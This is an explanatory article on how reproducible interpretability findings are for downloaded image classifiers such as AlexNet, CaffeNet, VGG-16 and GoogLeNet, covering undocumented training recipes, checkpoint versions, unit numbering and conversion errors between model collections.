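# Reproducibility of interpretability research on image classifiers trained by others

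## Interpreting a network that someone else trained

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the program arrives at its scores. Much of their work on image classifiers concerns a few neural networks that other people trained and put online, chiefly AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and ResNet-50. The download is a large file of numbers, which doesn't always come with a full account of the training that produced them. Whether a finding about the downloaded network also holds for other networks depends on that training.

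All four are convolutional networks, which consist of layers of units, also called neurons or channels. A unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. In a convolutional layer, the unit repeats this calculation with the same weights at every position in the image, so a pattern gets the same response in the top left corner as in the middle. AlexNet has about 60 million weights. A network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and which units feed into which. It determines the number of weights but not their values.

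To set a network's weights, a training program starts from random values, runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network, measures the error in the scores, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The training recipe covers what the trainers decide besides the architecture: which images to use, how to crop or mirror them (augmentation), how to measure the error (the loss), how large a step to take and when (the optimizer and its schedule), and when to stop. A random seed, the number that sets the computer's random-number generator, determines the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights. People download a checkpoint, which is the set of weights saved from one run at one moment.

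### The ImageNet task

The four networks all became famous through the ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, about 14 million of them by August 2014, and its makers ran the competition every year from 2010 on a subset of it. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that they gathered candidate images from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels. The version used from 2012 onwards has 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. In 2012 the organizers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, so 120 of the 1,000 are now dog breeds. Researchers who examine a network trained on this set can therefore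 expect to find many features that respond to parts of dogs.

Each image has one label even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the image doesn't indicate which of the two the labellers chose. The organizers let an algorithm name five categories per image and counted it right if any of them matched the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images the algorithm gets right under this rule, while top-1 accuracy counts only the category with the highest score. Many papers instead report the error, which is 100% minus the accuracy. AlexNet, which its three makers at the University of Toronto entered under the name SuperVision, won in 2012 with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The organizers did not release the test labels, and most experiments in the VGG paper, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image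 Recognition* (2014), used the validation images as the test set.

Both measures describe only a network's output. Two networks can score the same on both even if their individual units respond to different things. Matching accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two files contain the same network, and even weaker evidence that a finding about units in one will hold in the other.

### Feature visualization, attribution maps and circuits

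In feature visualization, a researcher picks a unit and generates an image that activates it strongly. A program starts from random noise, uses calculus to find which direction to change each pixel to raise the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces a fine-grained, noisy pattern that activates the unit but resembles no photograph. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes remedies, such as penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting and rotating the image slightly before each step. The picture therefore depends on the researcher's settings as well as on the network's weights. It can also mislead by showing only one facet of what a unit does. One GoogLeNet unit seemed from its picture to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, but more varied pictures and real photographs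 showed that it responded mostly to fur texture. Another unit responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, which have nothing obvious in common.

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a heat map laid over an image that shows how much each part of the image contributed to a given output, such as the score for "strawberry". The simplest version takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel and colours the pixels where a small change would move the score most. The map depends on the network's weights, the image and the preprocessing, meaning the resizing, cropping, channel order and scaling that turn the image into the network's input. Some networks require the user to subtract an average training image first. A user who subtracts something else gives the network a different input and may get a different map from the same photograph.

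*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them, where a feature is the pattern that a unit, or a combination of units in a layer, responds to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares tracing a circuit to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the weights as machine instructions and feature visualizations as makeshift variable names. A researcher chooses a unit, finds the earlier units with the largest weights into it, looks at what those units respond to, and reads the small grid of weights that connects each of them to the chosen unit. For one car-detecting unit in GoogLeNet, the grids show that windows in the upper part of the unit's field of view and wheels in the lower part raise its activation.

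An account of this kind is easy to test because it predicts what will change if someone edits the weights. But to connect units several layers apart, researchers often multiply the weights together and ignore the step that sets negative sums to zero, which can give misleading results. Voss and colleagues describe units that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture in either direction. In the multiplied-out weights, the two directions cancel, so fine texture appears to have no effect on these units. Researchers also mostly look at the large weights, so no one knows how much the many small ones matter.

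### Why researchers reuse released weights

The plainest reason to interpret a network that someone else trained is that training one takes a lot of work and computing time. *Brewing ImageNet*, the training guide for Berkeley's early deep-learning framework Caffe, assumes that the reader has already downloaded the images. It then covers resizing them, computing the average image, defining the network and choosing the solver settings, all before training begins. On a K40, a graphics processor of the time, each training image took about 5.2 milliseconds, so one pass over the 1.28 million images took almost two hours, and training requires many passes. *Brewing ImageNet* advises readers who only want a trained network to download the one provided and save the energy. Interpreting a network takes additional computing time, and OpenAI estimated that visualizing one systematically can take hundreds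 of hours of GPU time.

Reusing a trained network also makes studies comparable. If two groups test rival attribution methods on different networks, a difference in their results may come from the networks. Using the same weights rules out that explanation.

The reason most particular to this field is that a released file gives everyone the same numbered units. OpenAI built a public website, Microscope, around this idea, and the AI news site Synced (2020) covered its launch in April 2020. Microscope holds visualizations of the units in a small set of much-studied networks (eight in one sentence of the announcement, nine in another) and gives each unit its own link. The announcement's example is a claim that unit 447 of layer 4c in InceptionV1 detects cars, drawing on a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Any reader can look up the three units and judge the claim. Distill,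 the online journal that hosted the Circuits studies of this network, put its size at around 10,000 units, which a group of people could divide among themselves if they all used the same file.

The numbers are meaningful only within a particular file, though. In its announcement, OpenAI joked about having to ask "which of the five versions of InceptionV1" a colleague means. Even the output categories have no universal numbering. The Caffe developers sorted the category codes alphabetically and numbered them from 0 to 999, which differs from the numbering in the competition's official kit.

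### Reproduction and replication

Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" loosely, and interpretations of "reproducibility" differ even within one field (*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, 2024). The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) ties reproducibility to the original data and code, and replicability to new studies that answer the same question with their own data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) emphasizes the code and describes a replication as work by a different team that writes its own code, possibly uses different data, and gets qualitatively similar results. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) uses a finer scale, from repeating an experiment unchanged to testing the same hypothesis with a newly designed one.

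In interpretability the object under study is itself a trained network, so it is useful to distinguish reproduction from replication by whether the weights are the same. Reproduction means repeating an analysis on the same weights, with either the original code or new code, while replication means testing the same claim on weights from an independent training run. If a second group has the right weights and preprocessing and still cannot reproduce a result, one of the two analyses contains an error. If the group cannot replicate the result, it may still be correct but specific to the original network. Successfully reproducing a result with the original code does not show that the code is correct, because a second run on the same weights will repeat any mistake in it.

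### What a finding is a finding about

Most published work on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, relied on one released checkpoint. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) argued that conclusions from such work apply to that "artifact" but not automatically to the "procedure" that produced it, meaning the architecture, training data, initialization scheme and loss function. The same distinction applies to vision models. Olah and colleagues conjecture more broadly that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks, which they call universality. A study can therefore make a claim about one checkpoint, about an architecture trained by a certain recipe, or about trained vision networks in general.

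Each successive claim needs more evidence than the last. Suppose a group downloads a network and reports that unit 212 in its fourth layer detects dog muzzles, whichever way the dog is facing.

A claim about the checkpoint needs evidence only from the file. The group can optimize an image for the unit, collect photographs that activate it strongly and weakly, render muzzles from many angles, trace the weights that lead into the unit, and switch the unit off to see which scores fall. It should also record exactly which file it used and how it preprocessed the images, so that others can check the results.

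The sentence about unit 212 can't yet be used as a claim about the architecture and recipe, because "unit 212" means nothing in another network. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, leaves the network's computation unchanged, so nothing in training ties a function to a unit number. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) makes the same point about the components of language models. It proposes that two networks might instead correspond in what a component does, how deep in the network it sits, when in training it appears, which other components it connects to, or where it lies in the space of possible weights. Networks can match in some of these respects and not others. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four model sizes for components that attend to the immediately preceding token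 (a word or piece of a word), and found that they appeared at much the same stage of training in all the networks, while their positions varied considerably more.

So the group would have to restate its finding, perhaps as "networks of this design, trained this way, contain a unit in the middle layers that responds to dog muzzles from any side", decide in advance how to test for such a unit, train several networks from different seeds, and search all of them. If the group trained only one network and found a muzzle unit, it could rule out, at 95% confidence, only that this design and training produce one less than 5% of the time. Ten successes in ten runs would rule out any rate below about 74%. The original finding is weaker evidence than even a single success on a test fixed in advance, since the group presumably looked through the network for something interesting and reported what it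 found.

Sellam and colleagues' method suits graded results, such as the drop in accuracy on dogs after removing the unit. It averages the result over seeds, then resamples both the seeds and the test images many times to see how much the average varies. Researchers with a single checkpoint cannot estimate how much uncertainty comes from the seed. Evidence from multiple seeds is scarce, presumably because it takes so much computation. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, and each took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips.

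To support the claim about vision networks in general, the group would need to test networks with other architectures, other training recipes and, most importantly in this example, other training images. Muzzle units in a dozen ImageNet networks might only reflect the fact that 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds. The group would also have to check that it had found the same feature each time. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated but importantly different, and write that ideally one would show that the same weight structure forms in each network. Choosing which networks to sample is also difficult. Trott finds no clear principles for what a representative sample of language models would be, and I see no reason to think that the principles are clearer for vision models.

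If nobody knows how the downloaded network was trained, the group can still defend its claim about the checkpoint, because all the evidence for it comes from the file. Its claim about the recipe becomes doubtful, because the group cannot say what the recipe was. The unit may respond to muzzles from both sides because the trainers mirrored images at random, as in the Caffe guide, or it might have done so without mirroring. The group can train new networks using its best guess at the recipe. If muzzle units appear in them, it has learned something about the guessed recipe. If none appear, it cannot tell whether the seed or a wrong guess is the reason.

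BERT's exact training data, for example, are unavailable, so Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce the model exactly. They trained 25 copies on a newer dataset put together by the same method, and changed a few settings. The original's scores fell within the range of the copies' scores on most tasks, but it beat every copy on one test and did worse than every copy on another. They suggest that chance and differences in training may both be responsible.

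A claim about vision networks in general is weaker the more its evidence comes from networks with unknown training histories. Networks trained by known recipes can still support it. But if one network in a sample started from another's weights, or if several share unlisted training images, five networks that agree provide less evidence than five independent observations.

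## AlexNet and VGG in the Caffe model collection

The AlexNet weights in Caffe's collection do not come from the Toronto group that won the 2012 competition. Alex Krizhevsky, the AlexNet paper's first author, published his training program, cuda-convnet, but *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) lists no pretrained networks for it. Jia and colleagues estimated that replicating a published result could take a researcher or engineer months. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks that the Toronto group had trained separately.

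Donahue, Jia and colleagues at Berkeley made their own copy of AlexNet, described in *DeCAF* (2013). They followed the AlexNet paper closely and released the weights with a program that could run them without a graphics processor. They wanted other researchers to use the outputs of the late layers as ready-made image descriptions for tasks with too few photographs to train a large network. Their copy had a top-1 error of 42.9% on the validation images, against 40.7% for a single AlexNet. They named two departures from the paper. They squashed every photograph into a 256-by-256 square, whereas Krizhevsky's group had kept the proportions and cropped. They also left out a step, which the Caffe developers call relighting, that randomly shifts the colours of training images to imitate changes in illumination. Krizhevsky's group had reported that relighting reduced the error by more than one percentage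 point, so Donahue and colleagues thought its omission probably explained much of the gap.

Caffe succeeded the DeCAF software. It was the only one of the six frameworks Jia and colleagues compared that was still under development and offered both training and pretrained networks. They also published the recipe and code for each network, and called this crucial. In Caffe's first six months, many research projects at Berkeley and other universities adopted it.

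### What a Caffe release contained

In the format that Caffe (2014) set out, a release is a folder with a few text files. One defines the network. Another holds the solver settings, such as the size of each training step and when to reduce it. A readme gives the version of Caffe used in training, the training data, the main modelling choices and the licence. The weights are in a separate binary file, which contributors can host wherever they like. The readme can also include the address of the weights and their SHA1, a 40-character code calculated from the file. Caffe's download script checks the downloaded file against this code, which catches a damaged or substituted file. But the SHA1 is optional, and the format has no entry for the random seed or a training log.

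Berkeley bundled four networks of its own with Caffe: two versions of AlexNet, an object detector, and a GoogLeNet, a name shared by several different networks. Anyone could add others to a public wiki page, Caffe's *Model Zoo*, which grew to about 45 entries. Many contributors fine-tuned a bundled network, meaning they continued its training on new photographs, rather than starting from random weights. One entry is CaffeNet fine-tuned to distinguish 102 kinds of flower. The bundled networks became common subjects both directly, because researchers could run them with little effort, and indirectly, because other networks were trained starting from their weights. Two networks fine-tuned from CaffeNet may share a feature simply because both kept it from CaffeNet.

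### The two Berkeley AlexNets

Evan Shelhamer trained the AlexNet model bundled with Caffe. Its readme, *BAIR/BVLC AlexNet Model*, lists two differences from the 2012 paper: Shelhamer left out relighting, and he started the nonzero biases (constants that units add to their weighted sums) at 0.1 instead of 1. When the biases started at 1, the training error stayed flat, so the published recipe, as written, did not train a network in Caffe. Presumably some undocumented detail of Krizhevsky's program differed from Caffe.

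Shelhamer's network has a top-1 accuracy of 57.1% and a top-5 accuracy of 80.2% when tested on one central crop per image. Its top-1 error of 42.9% matches the figure Donahue and colleagues reported for the DeCAF network, which was trained separately in different software. A reader therefore cannot tell from the accuracy alone which of the two networks a study used.

The missing relighting matters most for claims about colour. Random colour shifts during training tend to make a network less sensitive to the tint of a photograph, so a researcher who finds many colour-sensitive units in the Berkeley weights can't assume that the Toronto network had as many.

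Jeff Donahue trained the other version, CaffeNet, which the developers call their reference model. He also left out relighting. Caffe's readme for this network mentions no change to the biases, but it does list a change to the architecture. CaffeNet applies pooling before normalization, the reverse of the order in the 2012 paper. Pooling keeps only the largest output of a unit in each small neighbourhood of the image, and normalization scales a unit's output down when nearby channels respond strongly at the same position.

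The order of pooling and normalization matters because two channels may respond most strongly at different positions. Suppose one channel outputs 4 and 3 at two adjacent positions, a neighbouring channel outputs 8 and 0 there, and a simplified normalization divides the first channel's output by one plus the neighbour's. In AlexNet, normalization comes first and gives 4/9 and 3, and pooling keeps the 3. In CaffeNet, pooling comes first and keeps the 4 and the 8, and normalization then gives 4/9. I chose these numbers to make the gap large, but any gap changes the input to the next layer, and training then fits that layer's weights to the changed input. A circuit traced through CaffeNet's early layers therefore comes from a slightly different design than AlexNet's.

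The readmes do not list every departure. Donahue followed Caffe's training guide, which calls for resizing every photograph to a 256-by-256 square regardless of its proportions, as was done for DeCAF. A wheel in a wide photograph therefore becomes a tall ellipse. Undistorted photographs contain somewhat different shapes from those CaffeNet was trained on, so testing with them could affect a careful measurement of, say, a curve detector.

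The released CaffeNet weights are a snapshot from iteration 310,000, but validation accuracy peaked 3,000 iterations later, at 57.412%. Shelhamer released his AlexNet weights from iteration 360,000, after accuracy had peaked at 57.258% at iteration 358,000. The most likely explanation is that the program tested the network more often than it saved the weights. Based on the speeds in the guide, an iteration covers about 256 images and takes about 1.3 seconds on a K40, so 3,000 iterations take roughly an hour and cover six-tenths of a pass through the images. CaffeNet's accuracy rounds to 57.4% at both points, and the features are probably almost the same too, though nobody seems to have compared them. However, a paper that describes its network as "CaffeNet, 57.412%" gives the accuracy of weights that Berkeley did not release, and a group that retrains CaffeNet and keeps the checkpoint with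 the best validation score uses a different stopping rule from Donahue's.

The accompanying text files also changed after the release. In October 2015, for example, a developer turned off mirroring for test images in CaffeNet's definition. The SHA1 covers only the weights, so it cannot be used to tell which version of the definition a study used.

### How Oxford trained VGG-16

VGG is named after the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford, where Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman built a series of networks to study the effect of depth. AlexNet's first layer processes patches of 11 by 11 pixels. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, all using patches of 3 by 3, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, more than twice as many as AlexNet.

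The released 16-layer VGG network has an unusually long training history of four successive runs. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* reports that deep networks could stall if they started from badly chosen random weights. Simonyan and Zisserman therefore first trained an 11-layer network, called A, from random weights. They copied some of its layers into the 16-layer network and trained that on photographs whose shorter side was 256 pixels. They used the result as the starting point for training at 384 pixels. Finally, they fine-tuned all the layers on photographs rescaled at random to between 256 and 512 pixels. Training a single network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors.

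The initialization of VGG-16 is hard to repeat from the paper. Simonyan and Zisserman write that they initialized the first four convolutional layers of the deeper networks from network A. But the second layer of A has 128 units and the second layer of VGG-16 has 64, so the weights don't fit if copied in order. VGG-16 does have layers with the right shapes further along, and they probably meant those. They later found that a better method of choosing random weights made the copying unnecessary. A group retraining VGG-16 today would therefore have good reason to skip it, but would then be following a different procedure from the one that produced the released weights.

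The chain also connects VGG-16 to VGG-19, which Oxford released alongside it. Both started with layers copied from network A, apparently from the same run. A unit that appears in both may therefore come from network A, particularly if it is in the copied layers.

The released VGG-16 is not the network from the 2014 competition either. Simonyan, writing as ksimonyan, calls it an improved version in *ILSVRC-2014 model (VGG team) with 16 weight layers*. The group's paper suggests that the improvement was fine-tuning all the layers on photographs of varying size. By the competition deadline, the group had fine-tuned only the fully connected layers this way.

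Oxford released less than Caffe's format called for. Simonyan posted the weights, a definition for running the network, the preprocessing and the accuracy, and described the training software as a custom framework based on Caffe. Several users asked for the training definition and the solver settings, apparently without getting them from Oxford. One user who tried to train network A first, as the paper describes, wrote that the error would not go down. The paper does give the main settings. The group trained for 370,000 iterations on batches of 256 images, starting with a step size of 0.01 and dividing it by ten each of the three times validation accuracy stopped improving. It therefore used the validation images both to decide when to reduce the step size and to score most of its experiments. This doesn't seem to have inflated the scores much, since the top-5 error was 7.5% on the validation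 images and 7.4% on the test images.

Users who ran the VGG file got a much higher top-5 error than the 7.5% Simonyan and Zisserman had reached. Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford, wrote a test definition in March 2015 and got a top-1 accuracy of 68.4% and a top-5 error of about 11.6%, using a single pass per image. Simonyan and Zisserman had used the same weights but applied the network across the whole photograph at three sizes and averaged the results. Another user got roughly Karpathy's accuracy and asked why it was below the 73.0% in the paper. The 73.0% came from a 16-layer network trained at a single size, which Oxford did not release.

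### Converted and retrained copies of VGG-16

Users of other frameworks soon wanted VGG-16 too, and most converted the Oxford weights. *VGG in TensorFlow* provides the Caffe weights in TensorFlow format. Shokh0 (2020), in *VGG-16 pre-trained model for Keras*, keeps a copy of an earlier direct conversion for Keras. The versions in VLFeat's *Pretrained models*, the list for the Matlab library MatConvNet, come from the Oxford project. nervetumer, in *neon VGG*, ported both Oxford networks to the neon framework but left out a training script, explaining that successful training might require details missing from the Caffe collection.

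All of these ports use weights from the same Oxford training run, so if four groups find the same texture detector in four frameworks, they have reproduced one finding three times but not replicated it.

A port can still handle the input incorrectly. The paper describes red-green-blue images, but the released file requires the channels in the order blue, green, red, with a fixed average subtracted from each. Two users of the release page asked which order was right. Someone who swaps red and blue will still get sensible classifications for many photographs, because the swap preserves shapes and brightness. But a feature visualization displayed in the wrong order would also swap the two colors, so a unit that responds to orange fur would appear to respond to blue fur.

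Other libraries trained VGG-16 again. MMClassification, an image-classification toolbox, lists a VGG-16 with a top-1 accuracy of 71.62%, with its own configuration file and training log, which strongly suggests a new training run. The three-point difference from Karpathy's 68.4% doesn't establish that the newer weights are better by that much, because the two tests may have prepared the images differently. MMClassification also lists a VGG-16 with batch normalization, which rescales each channel's outputs to a standard average and spread during training. *ImageNet pre-trained models with batch normalization* (2016) provides batch-normalized versions of AlexNet and VGG-19 for Caffe, with training code. These networks differ from the originals in architecture as well as in weights, so reproducing a finding in them is a harder test than reproducing it after a change of seed. If the finding doesn't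 appear, the cause could be the new run, the new training recipe or the batch normalization.

### How early studies identified their networks

Donahue and colleagues were among the first to look inside a network of this kind. They plotted the validation images by their activations using t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges points with many coordinates on a flat map so that similar points stay close together. The broad categories were mixed in the map for the first pooling layer, but indoor and outdoor scenes separated in the map for a late layer, even though the network was never trained with "indoor" or "outdoor" as a label. The same kind of grouping appeared on a separate collection of scene photographs. They reported the network's accuracy, described how it differed from AlexNet and released the weights. Because the result concerns a whole layer, another group could also look for it in a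 retrained network without matching individual units.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes individual channels, so reproducing its findings requires matching units. The paper presents a program that displays every channel's activations live while a person moves in front of a webcam. Channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer responded to the faces of humans, cats and lions across changes in size, pose and lighting, although none of the 1,000 ImageNet categories is a face. Channel 2 of the same layer responded most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. A researcher who looked only at the nine photographs that activated the channel most would have missed its response to flowers.

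Yosinski and colleagues call the network "our pre-trained DNN" and describe it as nearly identical to AlexNet, but with normalization after pooling, trained in Caffe on the 2012 images. That is CaffeNet's architecture. It is unclear from this description whether the weights are the ones Donahue trained, though "our" suggests a separate run. If the network was trained separately, channel 151 of the bundled CaffeNet may do something else entirely. Yosinski and colleagues put their network online, so others can reproduce the result on the right file. But a reader who sees "AlexNet" and "Caffe" might download the bundled AlexNet and look up channel 151 there.

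Model names in the collection can be misleading. Researchers at MIT contributed Places205-AlexNet, which they had trained on about 2.5 million photographs to recognize 205 kinds of scene. According to its description, it uses the architecture of the Caffe reference network, so it has CaffeNet's order of pooling and normalization. CaffeNet is therefore a better comparison for studying how scene training changes the features than Shelhamer's AlexNet, which differs in design as well as in training images.

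Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used attribution maps to compare classifiers, avoided the problem by posting the networks from their papers, so others can check the maps using the networks that produced them. For a 2016 study they trained a network on photographs that can have several correct labels. They warned users not to add a softmax, the usual last step that turns scores into probabilities that sum to one, because it would be wrong for this network. For a 2017 study of age and gender classification they posted networks based on CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16.

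### Differences between collections

Many later collections reuse the network names in Caffe's collection. In *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks*, Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues (2022) examined how much networks with the same name differ between collections. They identified 11 popular collections that developers maintain alongside a machine-learning framework, including Caffe's, and chose the four with the most image classifiers in common: TensorFlow Model Garden, ONNX Model Zoo, Torchvision and Keras Applications. Thirty-six architectures appeared in at least two of the four.

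They used the accuracy figures that the collections publish and did not run the networks themselves. The ten largest differences in top-1 accuracy between networks of the same name ranged from 1.23 to 2.62 percentage points. One point corresponds to 500 of the 50,000 validation images. Twelve of the 35 architectures with published top-1 figures differed by more than 0.96 points. Keras lists its 152-layer ResNet at 76.6%, while Torchvision lists one at 78.31%. Even Torchvision's 101-layer ResNet, at 77.37%, is more accurate than the 152-layer one from Keras. No collection was consistently the best. Torchvision had the highest top-1 accuracy for 48% of its networks and the lowest for 41%.

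These figures show that models with the same name can have different documented accuracies. They are weaker evidence that the weights differ. Karpathy and the Oxford group got top-1 accuracies almost seven points apart from the same VGG-16 file because they prepared and averaged the images differently. Some of the differences Montes and colleagues found could have the same cause.

Montes and colleagues measured latency, the time a network needs to process an image, by counting arithmetic operations, which does not depend on the computer. The ten largest differences ranged from 9% to 131%. The largest was for SqueezeNet 1.0, where Torchvision's network needed 2.31 times as many operations as ONNX's. They traced this to a labelling error, since ONNX had been offering version 1.1, which needs fewer operations, under the name of version 1.0. Three ResNet V2 networks from TensorFlow needed over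 85% more operations than the least demanding networks of the same name, mainly because they take images of 299 by 299 pixels instead of 224 by 224. An interpretability researcher could easily end up with a different network from the one named in the paper, as in the first case, or a different input, as in the second.

Montes and colleagues compared architectures by reading the documentation and source code and inspecting diagrams of the networks. Keras's 50-layer ResNet V2 has pooling steps on some of its shortcuts, the connections that carry a signal around a block of layers, while the network in the original paper does not. The Keras version needs 3.49 billion operations, compared with 4.12 billion for ONNX's, and its published accuracy is 76%, compared with 75.81%. An engineer might therefore prefer it, but a researcher who traces circuits along the shortcuts would be describing connections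 that other networks of that name lack. Montes and colleagues also report that the 101-layer ResNet V1 from ONNX and Keras has convolutions on its shortcuts, which they attribute to the later V2 paper. This is doubtful because the first ResNet paper already uses such convolutions where a block changes the number of channels.

Torchvision's AlexNet has no normalization layers, and its first layer has 64 units instead of the 96 described in the 2012 paper. Montes and colleagues call this incorrect. Torchvision cites a later paper by Krizhevsky, but they compared the network with the 2012 paper because only that one describes an architecture explicitly. They suggest that collections are using famous names to mean "based on" a design, and they recommend clearer naming.

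Montes and colleagues did not compare features, circuits or attribution maps. However, the two AlexNets have different layer sizes, so their units cannot be matched by number. For example, Torchvision's first layer has only 64 units, so it has no unit 80 on which to check a claim about unit 80 in the first layer of Shelhamer's network.

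## The original GoogLeNet weights and the Circuits studies

Berkeley and Oxford published most of the settings they used to train their networks. Google published much less about how it trained GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition and which the Circuits studies examine unit by unit. *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, describes the network's design layer by layer but covers its training in only two paragraphs and a few scattered remarks.

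GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights but, by its makers' count, a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet. Most of the network consists of nine blocks called Inception modules, labelled 3a to 5b. Each module sends its input through four parallel branches. Three end in convolutions over patches of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 positions, and the fourth pools its input before a convolution. The module then joins the branches' outputs into one numbered list of channels. If the list follows the order in the paper's diagram, unit 447 of module 4c, the car detector in OpenAI's example, is the last unit of the 5-by-5 branch. Software that joined the branches in another order could give the same unit a different number.

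### How Google trained GoogLeNet

Google trained GoogLeNet with DistBelief, its in-house system for spreading training over many machines, using ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. Several copies of the network worked on different images at once and sent updates to a shared set of weights asynchronously, without waiting for one another. A machine could read the weights, compute an update, and apply it after other machines had changed the weights. The order of the updates depended on how fast each machine ran, so even someone with the original code, images and random seed would be very unlikely to get the same weights again.

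Google trained GoogLeNet with momentum of 0.9, meaning that each update to the weights included 0.9 times the previous update. The step size fell by 4% every 8 epochs, or passes through the training images. At that rate, it would take 17 cuts, or 136 epochs, to halve. The Oxford group divided its step size by ten three times in about 74 epochs. So either Google trained for hundreds of epochs, or its step size was still fairly close to the starting value at the end. Szegedy and colleagues don't report the starting value, the batch size, or the length of training.

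Google also computed the final weights with Polyak averaging, which averages them over many training steps to smooth out the jitter of individual updates. A group that repeated the run but kept the weights from the last step would get somewhat different ones.

GoogLeNet's designers worried that the early layers might barely learn. Training computes the gradients, the rates at which the error changes with each weight, backwards from the output, multiplying by more numbers at each layer. If most of those numbers are small, the gradients shrink before they reach the early layers. The designers therefore attached two small extra classifiers to modules 4a and 4d. Each predicted the same 1,000 categories, and its error was added to the total with a weight of 0.3, so the lower layers received gradients that had passed through fewer layers. These auxiliary classifiers are not used after training.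 In later experiments they improved the results by only about 0.5%, and one of them was enough to get the same benefit.

The hardest part of the training to reconstruct is how the images were cropped. Training programs crop a random patch from each photograph, and Google substantially changed how it did this in the months before the competition. It further trained networks that had already converged, using other crops and sometimes also changing the learning rate or the amount of dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Google trained some networks mainly on smaller crops and others on larger ones. Szegedy and colleagues conclude that it is hard to give definitive guidance on the single best way to train these networks.

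"Going Deeper with Convolutions" recommends sampling patches that cover between 8% and 100% of the image, with a ratio of width to height between 3:4 and 4:3. But the GoogLeNet team verified this method only after the competition, so a group that follows it may not be training the network as the competition networks were trained. The difference could matter for any claim about size. Enlarging a crop that covers 8% of a photograph to the full input size magnifies everything in it about three and a half times compared with the whole photograph, so a network trained on many small crops gets many more close-ups of dogs' heads. If a researcher finds that a head detector in the released network responds most strongly to heads of a certain size, they can't tell whether this comes from the architecture or from the cropping used in training.

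### Seven networks with the same initial weights

Google's winning entry used seven networks, six with the design in the paper and one wider. It averaged their predictions over 144 crops of each photograph, for a top-5 error of 6.67%. A single network with a single crop had an error of 10.07%.

Szegedy and colleagues describe the seven networks as independently trained, but add that all of them started from the same initial weights "due to an oversight". The wider network can't have started from exactly the same weights, because its layers have different sizes, though it may have shared those that fitted. They also write that the seven differed only in how they sampled the images and in what order. That is hard to reconcile with their remark about changed dropout and learning rates, unless Google made those changes to all seven.

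The oversight matters because unit 447 could begin as the same random pattern in several networks that share initial weights, then develop into a car detector in each. Car detectors in all seven would be weaker evidence of reproducibility than car detectors in networks from seven different seeds. But the seven would be very useful for studying the effect of cropping, since the initial weights couldn't explain any difference between them. Google appears to have released only one network with the paper, so outsiders cannot make either comparison.

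### From the paper to Lucid's InceptionV1

In 2015, Google developers put a trained network on GitHub and described it as a reference network for the Inception model that complements the GoogLeNet paper. In the description, they did not say whether it was one of the seven competition networks or how the images were cropped, and they noted that the release was not an official Google product. The last recorded change, in October 2015, came from a user called Yangqing, presumably Yangqing Jia, who co-wrote both the GoogLeNet paper and the Caffe paper.

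Descriptions like this one can become separated from the file they describe. *Inception.torch*, a version for the Torch framework, includes Google's description word for word. A link above the description leads to a "newer version", which is Inception-v3, a different architecture. Someone who follows the link will get a network whose units don't correspond to those in the 2015 release.

TensorFlow's download server also hosted a file called inception5h.zip. A DeepDream notebook loads it and labels the resulting gallery "GoogLeNet". (DeepDream alters a photograph to exaggerate the patterns a network detects in it.) The file came with so little information that Pedersen, in *TensorFlow Tutorial #14*, called it "Inception 5h" after the zip file and wrote that it was unclear which Inception variant it contained. He had to guess that the training images were 200 to 300 pixels wide, although the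 GoogLeNet paper gives an input size of 224 by 224.

Pedersen chose the file partly because it seemed to make prettier pictures than Inception-v3. If interpretability researchers choose networks for similar reasons, the networks they study will look more interpretable than networks in general. There is no evidence that the Circuits researchers did this, but a network popular for its visualizations is not a random sample of networks.

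The best evidence about the name comes from a question-and-answer site. In *inception5h vs inception v4 what is 5h*, Subhash_Reddy asked why the file was not called Inception V5. Andrew Harp, writing as one of the people who had published it, answered that 5h "is equivalent to Inception V1" and that the developers had mixed up their numbering schemes. "Equivalent" could mean that the two have the same architecture or that they have the same weights. It is also unclear whether the GitHub file and the one in the zip archive came from the same training run.

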